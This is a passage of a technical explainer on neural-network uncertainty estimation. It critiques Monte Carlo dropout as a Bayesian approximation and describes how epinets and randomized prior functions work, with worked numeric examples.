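Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then tested their predictions far beyond the last measurement. With dropout off, a network predicted a value that made no sense, and did so with high confidence. Turning dropout on did not improve the mean prediction, but the spread of predictions grew with distance from the data when the network used ReLU units, whose output can rise without limit. The spread stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off.

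"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" tests a digit classifier on an image of a 1 rotated to 12 different positions, running the classifier 100 times on each. As the image rotated, the predicted label changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. Around the middle positions, the probability of the winning label varied between runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which would be a good reason to ask a person for the label.

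On ten regression datasets, dropout had a better log loss than both an older variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, another Bayesian approximation. For Boston house prices, the log loss was 2.46 with dropout and 2.57 with probabilistic backpropagation. When the researchers repeated the dropout experiment with a rate of zero, which removes the spread between the network's predictions, it was 2.59. Much of the score therefore came from the fit and from the noise level, which they had tuned on held-out data, so these results are limited evidence that dropout represents epistemic uncertainty well.

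Another experiment tested dropout in an agent that had to collect rewards in a simulated two-dimensional world. The agent chose each action from a single run of its network, with units dropped at random. It earned a reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored through occasional random moves needed 175. After about 1,000 batches, however, the dropout agent stopped improving because it was still making random moves.

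### A spread that need not shrink

Ian Osband argued in a 2016 paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that the spread of dropout's predictions need not shrink as data accumulate, even though epistemic uncertainty should. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer corrected a derivation in the 2016 paper and proved a general version of the objection. If the dropout rate and weight decay are fixed, copying the dataset any number of times leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. This holds for any architecture, because training minimises the average loss, which is the same for ten copies of a dataset as for one.

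In the one-weight example, every input equals 1 and the prediction is the weight itself. Let $m$ be the average label and $\theta$ the fitted weight, and leave out weight decay. When dropout switches the weight off, the prediction is zero whatever $\theta$ is, so only the other runs affect the fit, and they give $\theta=m$. The predictions then have

$$\text{mean}=(1-p)\,m,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=|m|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

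The dropout spread does not depend on the number of measurements. For $m=1$ and $p=0.2$, it is 0.4 after both nine and 99 measurements, while the exact spread falls from 0.316 to 0.1. The dropout spread is therefore somewhat too wide after nine measurements and four times too wide after 99. If the measurements average 0.1 instead, the dropout spread is 0.04, which is too narrow in both cases. If they average zero, it is zero, which indicates no uncertainty about the prediction.

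The width also depends on the size of the network. Osband and colleagues solved the same problem for a prediction that is the sum of several units. With an average label of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.2, their formula gives a spread of 0.15 for ten units and 0.05 for 100, again regardless of the number of measurements. Enlarging the network can therefore turn an underconfident model into an overconfident one, even when the data stay the same.

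A linear model is a special case, and new data can change what a larger network learns in ways that copies of existing data cannot. Osband and colleagues therefore also trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on increasing amounts of data. The dropout spread did not converge, while an ensemble trained on resampled data behaved more reasonably. They were proposing a rival method based on ensembles, and Osband later led the first paper on epinets.

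The persistent spread can also harm decisions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward slightly more often, and bases each choice on a single dropout run. Dropout always has some chance of switching off every unit behind the estimate for the better option. Osband and colleagues proved that the agent's expected losses then grow in proportion to the number of choices. With a better approximation to the posterior, they would grow only logarithmically.

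### Tying weight decay to the data

One reply is that the proof keeps weight decay fixed, whereas the variational argument requires it to fall as $1/N$. Copying the data then does change the fit. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, works out dropout for linear regression with a prior variance and noise variance of 1, which covers the one-weight example. The fitted weight becomes

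$$\theta=\frac{N}{N+1}\,m$$

For $m=1$ and $p=0.2$, the spread is now 0.36 after nine measurements and 0.396 after 99. Weight decay pulls the weight towards zero less strongly as data accumulate, so the weight grows and the spread grows with it. The method's uncertainty now depends on the number of measurements, but it increases with more data when it should decrease.

### Learning the dropout rate

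Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accepted the main point of the objection. With a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by making its weights smaller, which eventually prevents it from fitting the data. They called this a "degeneracy" and argued that the rate must fall towards zero as data accumulate.

A user can search for a good dropout rate by training with several and comparing their scores on held-out data. In the one-weight example with an average label of 1 and no weight decay, the rate that gives the correct spread is about 11% after nine measurements and about 1% after 99, so the search has to be repeated as the data grow. If the average label in that example is zero, no rate gives the correct spread. Using a separate rate for each layer multiplies the number of combinations to try.

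Concrete dropout learns the rate during training instead. For a layer with $K$ input units and learned matrix $M$, the divergence from the prior contributes

$$\frac1N\left(\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\|M\|^2-K\,\mathcal H(p)\right),\qquad \mathcal H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ is largest at $p=0.5$, so this term pushes the dropout rate towards one half, more strongly in a larger layer. The data-fit term pushes the rate towards zero and dominates as $N$ grows.

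Gradient methods can't adjust the rate through an on-or-off choice, so Gal and colleagues replaced each choice with a smooth function of a uniform random number $v$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde z=\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac1t\bigl(\log p-\log(1-p)+\log v-\log(1-v)\bigr)\right)$$

The unit's output is multiplied by $1-\tilde z$. At $p=0.2$ and a temperature $t$ of 0.1, $v=0.5$ leaves the unit almost fully on and $v=0.9$ switches it almost fully off. The code takes about 20 lines and adds very little computation.

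The thesis chapter proves for linear regression that the best rate does reach zero in the limit of unlimited data. Minimising the chapter's objective in the one-weight example gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\dfrac{N^2m^2}{2(N+1)}\right)}$$

For an average label of 1, the standard deviations are:

| Method | After 9 measurements | After 99 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.316 | 0.1 |
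| Dropout, rate 0.2, no weight decay | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dropout, rate 0.2, weight decay tied to the data | 0.36 | 0.396 |
| Dropout, learned rate, weight decay tied to the data | 0.117 | practically 0 |

A learned dropout rate makes the spread shrink, but in this example it shrinks far too fast. The correct spread falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of measurements, while the learned one falls exponentially and leaves the model badly overconfident. When the average label is zero, the learned rate is 0.5 and the spread is still zero. This is consistent with Osband and colleagues' reservation that concrete dropout doesn't guarantee how fast the approximation improves or how close it is to the exact posterior.

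In larger networks, the dropout rate can fall slowly as the amount of data grows. Gal and colleagues fitted a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to noisy data from a straight line. The rates were near 0.5 with ten data points and still between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty nevertheless decreased over that range, and the estimated noise approached its true value.

Learning the dropout rate gave mixed results on real data. On nine regression datasets, it gave a better log loss than ordinary dropout on four and a worse one on five, even after a final adjustment of the noise level. For labelling the parts of road scenes, it improved calibration and raised a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions from 67.2 to 67.4. That network's earlier rate had been tuned by hand.

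The objective can also select a poor dropout rate. In experiments for *Deep Insights*, it agreed well with test performance at two noise levels. At a third, it selected a rate of 0.5, although the network predicted better without dropout. The agreement returned with 1,000 times as much data. The chapter suggests, as one possible explanation, that the dropout rate may be part of the model itself rather than part of the approximation to its posterior.

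### An undefined divergence

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) raised a separate objection to the mathematics of the variational argument in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*. They examined a related method that multiplies weights by Gaussian noise instead of switching units off, and that uses a prior proportional to $1/|w|$, which has infinite total probability. They proved that for standard networks the posterior generally has infinite total probability too, so the method has no valid posterior to approximate. Monte Carlo dropout normally assumes a Gaussian prior, so this objection does not apply to it.

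A year later, the same three researchers published an objection that does apply here. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) showed that the divergence in the dropout argument is undefined. In the one-weight example, $q$ puts all its probability on two exact values, while a Gaussian prior gives any single exact value a probability of zero. The divergence uses the ratio of these probabilities, which here would mean dividing by zero.

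Gal and Ghahramani had already proposed replacing each exact value with a very narrow Gaussian, and Gal had also suggested using a grid of discrete values instead. Hron and colleagues proved that, under reasonable conditions, both fixes lead to the same objective once one subtracts a constant that grows without limit. They named this objective the quasi-KL divergence. It gives the same gradients for the weights as before, so the training procedure doesn't need to change.

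Unlike the usual objective in variational inference, the repaired one is not a lower bound on $\log p(\mathcal D)$, so users cannot compare priors with it in the usual way. Hron and colleagues suggest this may be why users have to choose the prior's settings by testing on held-out data. The repair also does not establish how close the two-valued distribution is to the true posterior, so the problem of the non-shrinking spread remains.

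### Dropout's standing in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still accept the variational account of Monte Carlo dropout. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) classifies the method as posterior sampling. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) extends the variational argument to networks that randomly skip whole blocks of layers.

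Others accept that dropout approximates Bayesian inference but doubt that the approximation is good. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) says that random masks explore too few of the possible weights to represent the posterior. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) says that dropout tends to underestimate the posterior variance. Dropout can also overestimate it, as in the one-weight example, where a fixed dropout rate can make the spread four times too large. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) reports that the scale of the uncertainty can vary between datasets and rise for data points of large magnitude, as one would expect if it grows with the size of the weights and inputs.

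Users often choose the dropout rate for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) tried a range of dropout rates and weight decays and kept the most accurate pair, a rate of 12.5% and a decay of 0.01. Accuracy was highest for rates between 8% and 18%. In the one-weight formula, raising the rate from 8% to 18% increases the spread by about 40%, so a choice that hardly affects accuracy can noticeably change the stated uncertainty.

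Such a spread may still help rank inputs. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) scored examples by disagreement among predictions to decide which to label next. With dropout, the scores fell within a narrow range. According to the paper, such scores might be good enough for picking the most uncertain example, but it used a richer approximation because the scores themselves also had to be accurate.

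Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) ran the most direct recent test in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They fitted models to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, with a gap in the middle. The uncertainty bands of a Gaussian process and a sampled Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere.

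The two-weight example, in which every training input is (1, 1), shows how this can happen. Dropout switches the two weights off independently, so it gives the same spread at the familiar input (1, 1) as at the unfamiliar input (1, −1). With an average label of 1, a dropout rate of 0.2 and no weight decay, that spread is 0.31. After nine measurements, the exact spreads are 0.32 at (1, 1) and 1.41 at (1, −1), so dropout happens to be close at the familiar input but is far too confident at the unfamiliar one.

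Djupskås and colleagues used small networks and simple problems, and say that fully rejecting the method would take further experiments. They also kept the dropout rate at 0.15 and the weight decay constant as the data grew, so they did not test either reply to Osband's objection. When they combined dropout networks trained from different random starting weights, the band did widen where data were missing, but training several networks gives up much of the saving in computation that made dropout attractive.

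## Epinets and the case for putting uncertainty in the predictions

An epinet adds random variation to a network's outputs without changing the network's own weights. Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout vary the weights, which makes the predictions vary. Osband and colleagues consider the distribution over weights unnecessary. They argue that people act on a network's predictions, so only the spread of the predictions has to be right, and a small extra network might produce that spread with less computation than many versions of a large one.

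### Functions instead of weights

Very different weights can give the same predictions. In the two-weight example, where every training input is (1, 1), the weights 0.5 and 0.5 give the same prediction for that input as 0.9 and 0.1. In a larger network, swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. A distribution over weights therefore partly describes differences that don't affect the predictions. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs of Izmailov and colleagues, for example, some weights clearly differed between chains whose predictions mostly agreed.

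Osband and colleagues also cite de Finetti's theorem, which concerns data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. According to the theorem, such data behave as if someone had first fixed a hidden object (here the coin's bias) and then drawn each observation independently. Bayesian neural networks use the base network's weights as the hidden object, but the theorem equally allows it to be the function that relates inputs to labels. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) gives the same reason for the design of an epinet in Meta's system for recommending new content.

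This is a good argument against requiring a distribution over weights, but it does not show that an epinet's spread is the right one. Bayes' rule specifies how to update a distribution over weights, but epistemic neural networks generally do not update by it, as the same DeepMind team acknowledges in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023). One can also accept the argument and remain Bayesian, since some researchers apply Bayesian inference directly to functions.

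### What counts as an epistemic neural network

An epistemic neural network (ENN) consists of a function $f_\theta(x,z)$ with weights $\theta$, and a reference distribution $P_Z$ that supplies the epistemic index $z$. Its joint prediction for several inputs is

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\int P_Z(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(f_\theta(x_t,z)\bigr)_{y_t}$$

In practice, one draws $M$ values of $z$, applies each to all the inputs, and averages, as in the earlier formula for joint predictions.

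Let $z$ be a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian. A network that assigns probability 1 to "rabbit" when $z$ is positive and to "duck" when $z$ is negative produces the missing-data column of the earlier table, while a network whose predictions do not depend on $z$ produces the noise column.

The definition is broad enough to cover all the methods discussed so far:

| Method | Epistemic index | Output for a given index |
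|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Anything | The same for every index |
| Deep ensemble of $K$ copies | A whole number from 1 to $K$, all equally likely | The output of copy number $z$ |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A random choice of units to switch off | The output without those units |
| Bayes by Backprop | Gaussian noise for every weight | The output with weights $\mu+\sigma z$ |
| Epinet | A short list of Gaussian numbers | The base network's output plus a term that depends on $z$ |

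DeepMind's code library for epistemic neural networks pairs each network with a function that draws index values, so the same program can train an ensemble or an epinet.

An epinet's index $z$ is random noise from a distribution that the designer fixes in advance. Training changes how the network responds to the index but not the distribution, so it is a mistake to describe the index as "learned", as people sometimes do. A value of $z$ has no meaning by itself. Before training, $z=1$ selects one function from a family, and after training it selects a different function that fits the data better.

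### The parts of an epinet

The full model adds three terms:

$$f_\theta(x,z)=\underbrace{\text{base}_\zeta(x)}_{\text{base network}}+\underbrace{\text{learnable}_\eta(\phi(x),z)+\text{prior}(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{epinet}}$$

The base network has weights $\zeta$ and computes an ordinary prediction, which does not depend on $z$.

The features $\phi(x)$ are numbers the base network has already computed for its prediction, usually the values of its last hidden layer. They give the epinet a processed description of the input, so the epinet doesn't have to learn to recognise objects from raw pixels. The features can also include the input itself.

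During training, a stop-gradient treats the features passed to the epinet as fixed numbers when weight changes are computed. The epinet can adapt to the features, but the base network isn't trained to make them more useful to the epinet. Osband and colleagues use the stop-gradient because they found that training with it more reliably produced models that did well on new data.

The learnable part has weights $\eta$ and is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. Its input is a single list containing the features and the index. If the index has $D$ numbers and there are $C$ classes, the MLP produces a table $M$ with $D$ rows and $C$ columns, and the epinet combines the table with the index:

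$$\text{learnable}_\eta(\phi,z)=\operatorname{mlp}_\eta([\phi,z])^\top z,\qquad\text{so the score for class }c\text{ is }\sum_{k=1}^{D}M_{kc}\,z_k$$

Suppose the index is $(1,-0.5)$, the "rabbit" column of the table is $(0.4,\,0.2)$ and the "duck" column is $(-0.4,\,0.6)$. The learnable part then adds $0.4-0.1=0.3$ to the score for "rabbit" and $-0.4-0.3=-0.7$ to the score for "duck". If the base network scores the two labels equally and we leave out the prior network, the probability of "rabbit" for this index rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

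The index enters this formula twice, once as an input to the MLP and once in the final multiplication. Because the MLP receives $z$, the table can change with the index, and doubling $z$ need not double the output. An epinet's spread of scores can therefore be lopsided, whereas a linear response to a Gaussian index would always produce a symmetric, bell-shaped spread. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), which reimplemented the epinet for comparison with another method, describes the output as linear in $z$, but that would be true if the table stayed the same for every index.

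The prior network has random weights that training never changes. The learnable part usually starts with outputs close to zero, so at first nearly all the variation comes from the prior network. Osband and colleagues describe its design and scale as "essential for good performance". For their synthetic tests, they used a separate small random network $p^i$ for each number in the index and added up their outputs:

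$$\text{prior}(x,z)=\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{D}p^i(x)\,z_i$$

The constant $\alpha$, the prior scale, sets how much the predictions vary before training. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024), by a different team, also combines a frozen prior with a trainable part and has an adjustable prior scale.

When Nair and colleagues adapted the epinet to physics problems, they kept the stop-gradient, the learnable part and the fixed prior, but treated the output as random even when the index $z$ is fixed. Variation in the output at a fixed $z$ then represents noise, so the model can express both noise and uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

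### Five index values and a band

A regression example with a one-number index shows how the terms combine. Suppose that for some input the base network predicts 10 and the prior network gives $2z$. The MLP's table is then a single number, which the epinet multiplies by $z$. Here are five convenient values of $z$, with made-up outputs from a trained MLP:

| $z$ | MLP output | Learnable term | Prior term | Final output |
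|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.6 | 1.6 | −2 | 9.6 |
| −0.5 | −1.6 | 0.8 | −1 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.7 | 1 | 10.3 |
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 | 2 | 10.7 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −2.4 | 4 | 11.6 |

The five outputs have a mean of 10.4 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so a band of two standard deviations on either side of the mean runs from about 9.0 to 11.8. Before training, when the learnable term is zero, the same index values would give outputs of 8, 9, 11, 12 and 14, and a band from about 6.5 to 15.1. Training has cancelled most of the prior network's variation at this input.

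The mean differs from the base network's prediction of 10, partly because these five index values happen to average 0.4. With more draws, the prior term would average close to zero. The learnable term can still have a non-zero average because the MLP's output changes with $z$. Adding an epinet can therefore shift a prediction as well as give it a range of uncertainty.

### Training

An epinet needs no special optimiser. Each training step goes as follows:

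1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Draw several values of $z$ from the fixed distribution.
3. Compute the ordinary loss for every pairing of an example with an index value, and average the results.
4. Change the trainable weights to reduce this average, leaving the prior network as it is.

With $n_B$ examples and $n_Z$ index values, the loss for classification is

$$\frac{1}{n_Bn_Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n_B}\sum_{j=1}^{n_Z}-\ln\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i,z_j)\bigr)_{y_i}+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

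where the last term is weight decay. The program computes the loss for each index value before averaging, so every value has to give good predictions on its own.

In the regression example, suppose the measured value is 10.5 and the loss is the squared error. The average loss over the five outputs is 0.518, of which only 0.01 is the squared error of their mean and 0.508 is their variance. Training therefore reduces the spread of the outputs at the training inputs, and an epinet is informative only if the spread remains where data are missing.

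The loss also scores one label at a time, although an epinet is meant to make good joint predictions. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem surprising, and explain that the fixed prior network makes the learnable part solve a slightly different fitting problem for each value of $z$.

They recommend a change to the loss for data in which the amount of noise varies greatly between inputs. Each training example $i$ gets a random direction $c_i$, a vector of length 1 that stays the same throughout training. The program then ignores the example for any index value that satisfies

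$$c_i^\top z\le\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard Gaussian. For $p=0.2$ that point is −0.84, so each example drops out for a fifth of index values. Different index values then learn from different subsets of the data, much like the members of an ensemble trained on resampled data. The experiments on synthetic problems and photographs did not use this variant.

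### Prediction

For each prediction, the base network runs once, and its output and features are stored. The epinet then runs once for each of many sampled index values, and each result is added to the stored output. The sums are samples that can be used to compute a band or averaged probabilities, as with the other methods.

*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) averages the predictions from 1,000 index values on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, as Osband and colleagues do. For each index value, the epinet takes about 1.6 million multiplications in its learnable part and as many again in a matching part of the prior network, so 1,000 values take about 3.2 billion. A single run of ResNet-50, the smallest base network in those experiments, takes about 4 billion. This is consistent with Osband and colleagues' report that the epinet accounts for less than half of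 the total computation. Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs would need ten passes through the whole base network.

Users can choose the number of index values after training. Osband and colleagues tried between 10 and 3,000 on ImageNet. Even a few gave better joint predictions than the base network alone, and the joint log loss was still improving above 1,000. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* notes that the approach is efficient if the epinet is smaller than the base network and the hardware can process many index values together.

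### Frozen and jointly trained base networks

One of the two ways to train the combination is to add an epinet to a finished network, freeze that network's weights and train only the epinet's learnable part. The stop-gradient then has no effect, because the base network can't change. This option is attractive for a large model that somebody else has trained, and Osband and colleagues used it for ImageNet. They trained their ResNets for 90 passes through the data, and each epinet needed nine more.

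The alternative is to train both networks together from the start, as the same team did on the Neural Testbed, its collection of synthetic classification problems. The stop-gradient matters here because it prevents the combined loss from updating the base network through the features it supplies to the epinet. The base network still learns from that loss through its own output. Meta's recommendation system also has trainable weights in both its base network and its epinet.

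Freezing the base network has a drawback if its features omit relevant information. If two images produce identical features, an epinet that receives only those features has to give both the same spread, even if one image is familiar and the other is not. On ImageNet, part of the prior network works directly on the pixels, so it can vary between two such images, but the learnable part still receives only the features and the index.

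These are the settings that Osband and colleagues used:

| Setting | ImageNet | Neural Testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | Frozen ResNet with 50 to 200 layers | Two hidden layers of 50 units, trained jointly |
| Numbers in the index | 30 | 8 |
| Features | Last hidden layer | Input and last hidden layer |
| Learnable part | One hidden layer of 50 units | Two hidden layers of 15 units |
| Prior network | A copy of the learnable part's design, plus 30 small image networks | 8 networks with two hidden layers of 5 units |
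| Index values per training step | 5 | 8 |

The testbed suits this prior network well because the testbed's data also come from random networks with two hidden layers. Osband and colleagues adjusted the prior scale and weight decay to the number of examples and the amount of noise in each kind of problem. Someone with a new collection of photographs has no such generator to copy when designing the prior network and may not know the noise level.

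### How small is the ImageNet epinet?

One can count the learnable part's weights from the stated sizes. ResNet-50's last hidden layer has 2,048 units, and the index adds 30 numbers, so the MLP has 2,078 inputs. With 50 hidden units and a table of 30 rows and 1,000 classes as output, the number of weights (including one constant per unit) is

$$(2{,}078\times50+50)+(50\times30{,}000+30{,}000)=1{,}633{,}950$$

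ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, roughly 16 times as many as the MLP. Nearly all of the MLP's weights are in its output layer, whose size grows with the number of classes multiplied by the length of the index. The same design would need over 150 million weights in that layer for a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens.

The learnable part accounts for only a minority of the epinet. The prior network has a second MLP of the same size, plus 30 small convolutional networks, which scan the image with filters. The size of these networks depends on whether the filters can extend past the image's edge, which Osband and colleagues do not specify. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that an example in the documentation of Haiku, the software behind DeepMind's library, gives to ResNet-50, the totals are:

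| Component | Weights | Does epinet training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | About 26 million | No |
| Learnable MLP | 1.6 million | Yes |
| Matching MLP in the prior network | 1.6 million | No |
| 30 convolutional networks in the prior network | 2.3 million or 6.2 million | No |

The whole epinet thus has between 5.6 and 9.4 million weights, about 22 to 36% of the size of ResNet-50. This is consistent with Osband and colleagues' statement that the combined model is smaller than two copies of the base network, but not with *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, which describes both parts of the epinet as "several orders of magnitude smaller" than the ResNet. Even ResNet-200, with about 65 million weights, is only about 40 times the size of the learnable part and 8 to 16 times the size of the prior network.

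On the testbed, the epinet is larger relative to its base network. For a problem with ten input numbers, the base network has about 3,200 weights and the epinet about 2,300, a third of them in the prior network. An epinet saves the most when the base network is large and there are few classes.

### Which settings matter

Osband and colleagues tested how sensitive the epinet is to its settings by changing one at a time and keeping the others at their defaults. For ImageNet, they used the epinet on ResNet-50.

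| Setting | Neural Testbed | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Length of index | 4 to 12: longer improved marginal and joint predictions | 10 to 40: longer improved joint predictions, but not necessarily marginal ones |
| Prior scale | 0.03 to 3: smaller improved marginal predictions; extremes in either direction harmed joint ones | 0 to 4: results worsened quickly at large values |
| Weight decay | 0 to 2: very small and very large values both did harm | 0 to 0.01: little effect overall; large values improved joint predictions and slightly harmed marginal ones |
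| Hidden layers in the learnable part | 0 to 3: little effect | 1 or 2: the second layer made results worse |
| Index values per training step | Not tested | 1 to 16: little effect |

A longer index probably helps because it allows more kinds of variation. In the testbed's prior network, each number in the index sets the weight of one random network, so an index of eight numbers can only produce weighted sums of the same eight networks. A longer index also requires a larger output layer.

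The prior scale is harder to choose. On the testbed, reducing it improved marginal predictions, but reducing it too far harmed joint ones. Most users have one label per input and tune their models on marginal scores, which would push an epinet's prior scale down and could make the model overconfident where it has little data. The prior scale therefore poses much the same difficulty as a Bayesian network's prior over weights, although users can plot the prior network's outputs before training to see how widely they vary.

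The ImageNet results do not show how much the prior network contributes. The prior network has two parts, each with its own scale, and the sweep included runs with each scale set to zero. Only one setting changed at a time, so the other part stayed active at its normal scale of 1 and no run removed the whole prior network.

Other settings mattered less. On the testbed, widening the hidden layers in the learnable part stopped helping once they were large enough, and widening the prior networks gave only small gains beyond a certain point. On ImageNet, label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully certain, had little effect.

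On ImageNet, dividing the final scores by a temperature below 1 after training improved the results, most of all the joint log loss. This makes each sampled prediction more extreme, so the epinet's unadjusted predictions were underconfident by that measure. The adjustment resembles a cold posterior, but a cold posterior narrows the differences between samples' scores, while this adjustment widens them because it multiplies every score by the same factor.

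### Every Bayesian network is an epistemic network

Osband and colleagues prove that, for any Bayesian neural network built on any base network, an ENN can give the same joint predictions for every set of inputs. They also prove that some ENNs make joint predictions that no Bayesian neural network built on the same base network can match.

The first half of the proof turns random noise into random weights. In the one-weight example, nine measurements that average 1 give a posterior with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.316. If $z$ is a standard Gaussian number, then $0.9+0.316z$ has exactly that distribution, so the ENN

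$$f(x,z)=(0.9+0.316\,z)\,x$$

makes the same predictions as the Bayesian network. The posterior need not be Gaussian. To imitate dropout with a rate of 0.2, set the weight to zero when $z$ is below −0.84, which happens a fifth of the time, and to its fitted value otherwise. For many weights, one uses an index with one number per weight and works through the weights in order, choosing each according to its distribution given the earlier ones. This construction, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, can turn Gaussian noise into any distribution over the weights. Running the base network with the resulting weights gives the required ENN.

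The second half needs only one counterexample. Let the base network be $wx$, with no constant term. Whatever the weight, its prediction at $x=0$ is zero, so a Bayesian network built on it has no uncertainty there. Now define an ENN that adds a random shift:

$$f(x,z)=wx+vz$$

If $v$ is not zero, the prediction at $x=0$ varies with $z$, and no distribution over $w$ can reproduce this.

The theorem shows that, for a given base network, ENNs can represent more distributions over functions than Bayesian neural networks can. Some of the additional distributions will be better than any a Bayesian network can represent, and others will be useless, so the theorem has less to do with quality than it may appear. The counterexample disappears if the base network has a constant term, because a Gaussian distribution over the constant produces the same shift. An early version of Osband and colleagues'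 paper even treated the two classes as equivalent, since one can relabel $z$ as extra weights of a larger network and call its distribution a posterior. The later theorem rules this out by holding the base network fixed.

The first half also guarantees only that a suitable ENN exists. That ENN may need as many index numbers as the base network has weights, and the proof does not ensure that training would find it. An epinet with 30 index numbers and 50 hidden units is far from this construction. The early version of the paper similarly states that rewriting a method as an ENN does not improve its approximation to the posterior.

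The simplest epinets are in fact Bayesian networks in another notation. If the base network is linear, $\zeta^\top x$, and the epinet is $z^\top\eta x$, then

$$f(x,z)=\zeta^\top x+z^\top\eta x=(\zeta+\eta^\top z)^\top x$$

which is the base network with Gaussian weights whose mean is $\zeta$ and whose covariance is $\eta^\top\eta$. The same algebra applies to the last layer of a deep network. A linear epinet on the last hidden layer is equivalent to a Gaussian distribution over the output layer's weights, with all the earlier weights fixed. The MLP and the image networks in the prior are what take an epinet beyond this.

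Osband and colleagues added a linear epinet to a classifier with two inputs and two classes and compared its map of uncertainty with one from a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler. The maps looked broadly similar but differed significantly in places, because Gaussian weights impose a symmetry that the true posterior lacks. The team expected more complex epinets to do better.

A network's form also does not determine what the spread in its predictions means. In their ImageNet tests, Osband and colleagues included a method that other researchers had designed to model aleatoric uncertainty, specifically label noise that varies between inputs. They found they could write this method as a particular kind of epinet.

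## Why an epinet's spread can track missing data

An epinet's training loss favors outputs that don't depend on the index $z$. In the earlier example with five index values, nearly all of the average loss came from the variance of the outputs, so a network that gave the same output for every $z$ would have had a lower loss. Log loss also favors this, because at each training input the loss averaged over index values is lowest when the network makes the same good prediction for all of them.

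Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman raised this doubt about predictors that output a distribution over probabilities. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), they showed that the loss functions proposed for such predictors do not reward a faithful account of epistemic uncertainty. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), they generalised the result and concluded that no loss function seems to reward such an account.

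The useful part of an epinet's spread must therefore come from something other than the loss. One source is the prior network, which training can't change. Another, in some versions, is random noise added to the training targets.

### A fixed network that training has to cancel

The idea of a fixed random network comes from the 2018 paper in which Osband and colleagues also criticised dropout. They called such networks randomized prior functions and applied them to an ensemble. For each copy $k$ in the ensemble:

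1. Draw a network $p_k$ with random weights and freeze it.
2. Make a slightly altered version of the training data.
3. Train a second network $f_k$ so that the sum $f_k+p_k$ fits that version.
4. Use the sum as the copy's prediction.

At a training input, each $f_k$ is trained to output the target minus $p_k$'s contribution, so the sums are all close to the target even though each copy has a different fixed part. Where there are no data, $f_k$ is not trained to offset $p_k$, so the sums can differ.

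In the two-weight example, every training input is (1, 1). Suppose one copy has fixed weights of 0.8 and −0.6, so before training it predicts 0.2 at (1, 1) and 1.4 at (1, −1). Another copy has fixed weights of −0.5 and 0.4, so it predicts −0.1 and −0.9. The trainable weights start at zero, and each training step changes both by the same amount because the two input numbers are always equal. After nine measurements that average 1, the copies predict 0.96 and 0.94 at (1, 1). They still predict 1.4 and −0.9 at (1, −1), because equal changes to the two weights cancel there.

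In an epinet, each value of $z$ selects a different prior function, and a single learnable network has to cancel all of them. To make the epinet's output independent of $z$ everywhere, the learnable network would have to learn the exact negative of the prior network, but the loss encourages this only at the training inputs.

Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Hypermodels for Exploration* that random starting weights are not a practical substitute for an extra fixed network. The weights would have to be large to express much prior uncertainty, and gradient descent would then train too slowly. Another option is a form of weight decay that pulls each copy's weights towards its own random draw instead of towards zero. For linear models, this is equivalent to adding a fixed network. In reinforcement learning with deep networks, however, Osband and colleagues found that the fixed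 network worked much better. They suggest that imposing prior beliefs on a few outputs makes more sense than imposing them on a huge number of weights.

How far the cancellation extends beyond the data depends on how the trainable network generalises. If the network carries the cancellation over to unfamiliar inputs, the spread will be too small there. If it generalises very little, the spread will be wide even between neighbouring data points, and the loss doesn't correct either fault.

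### Noise in the targets

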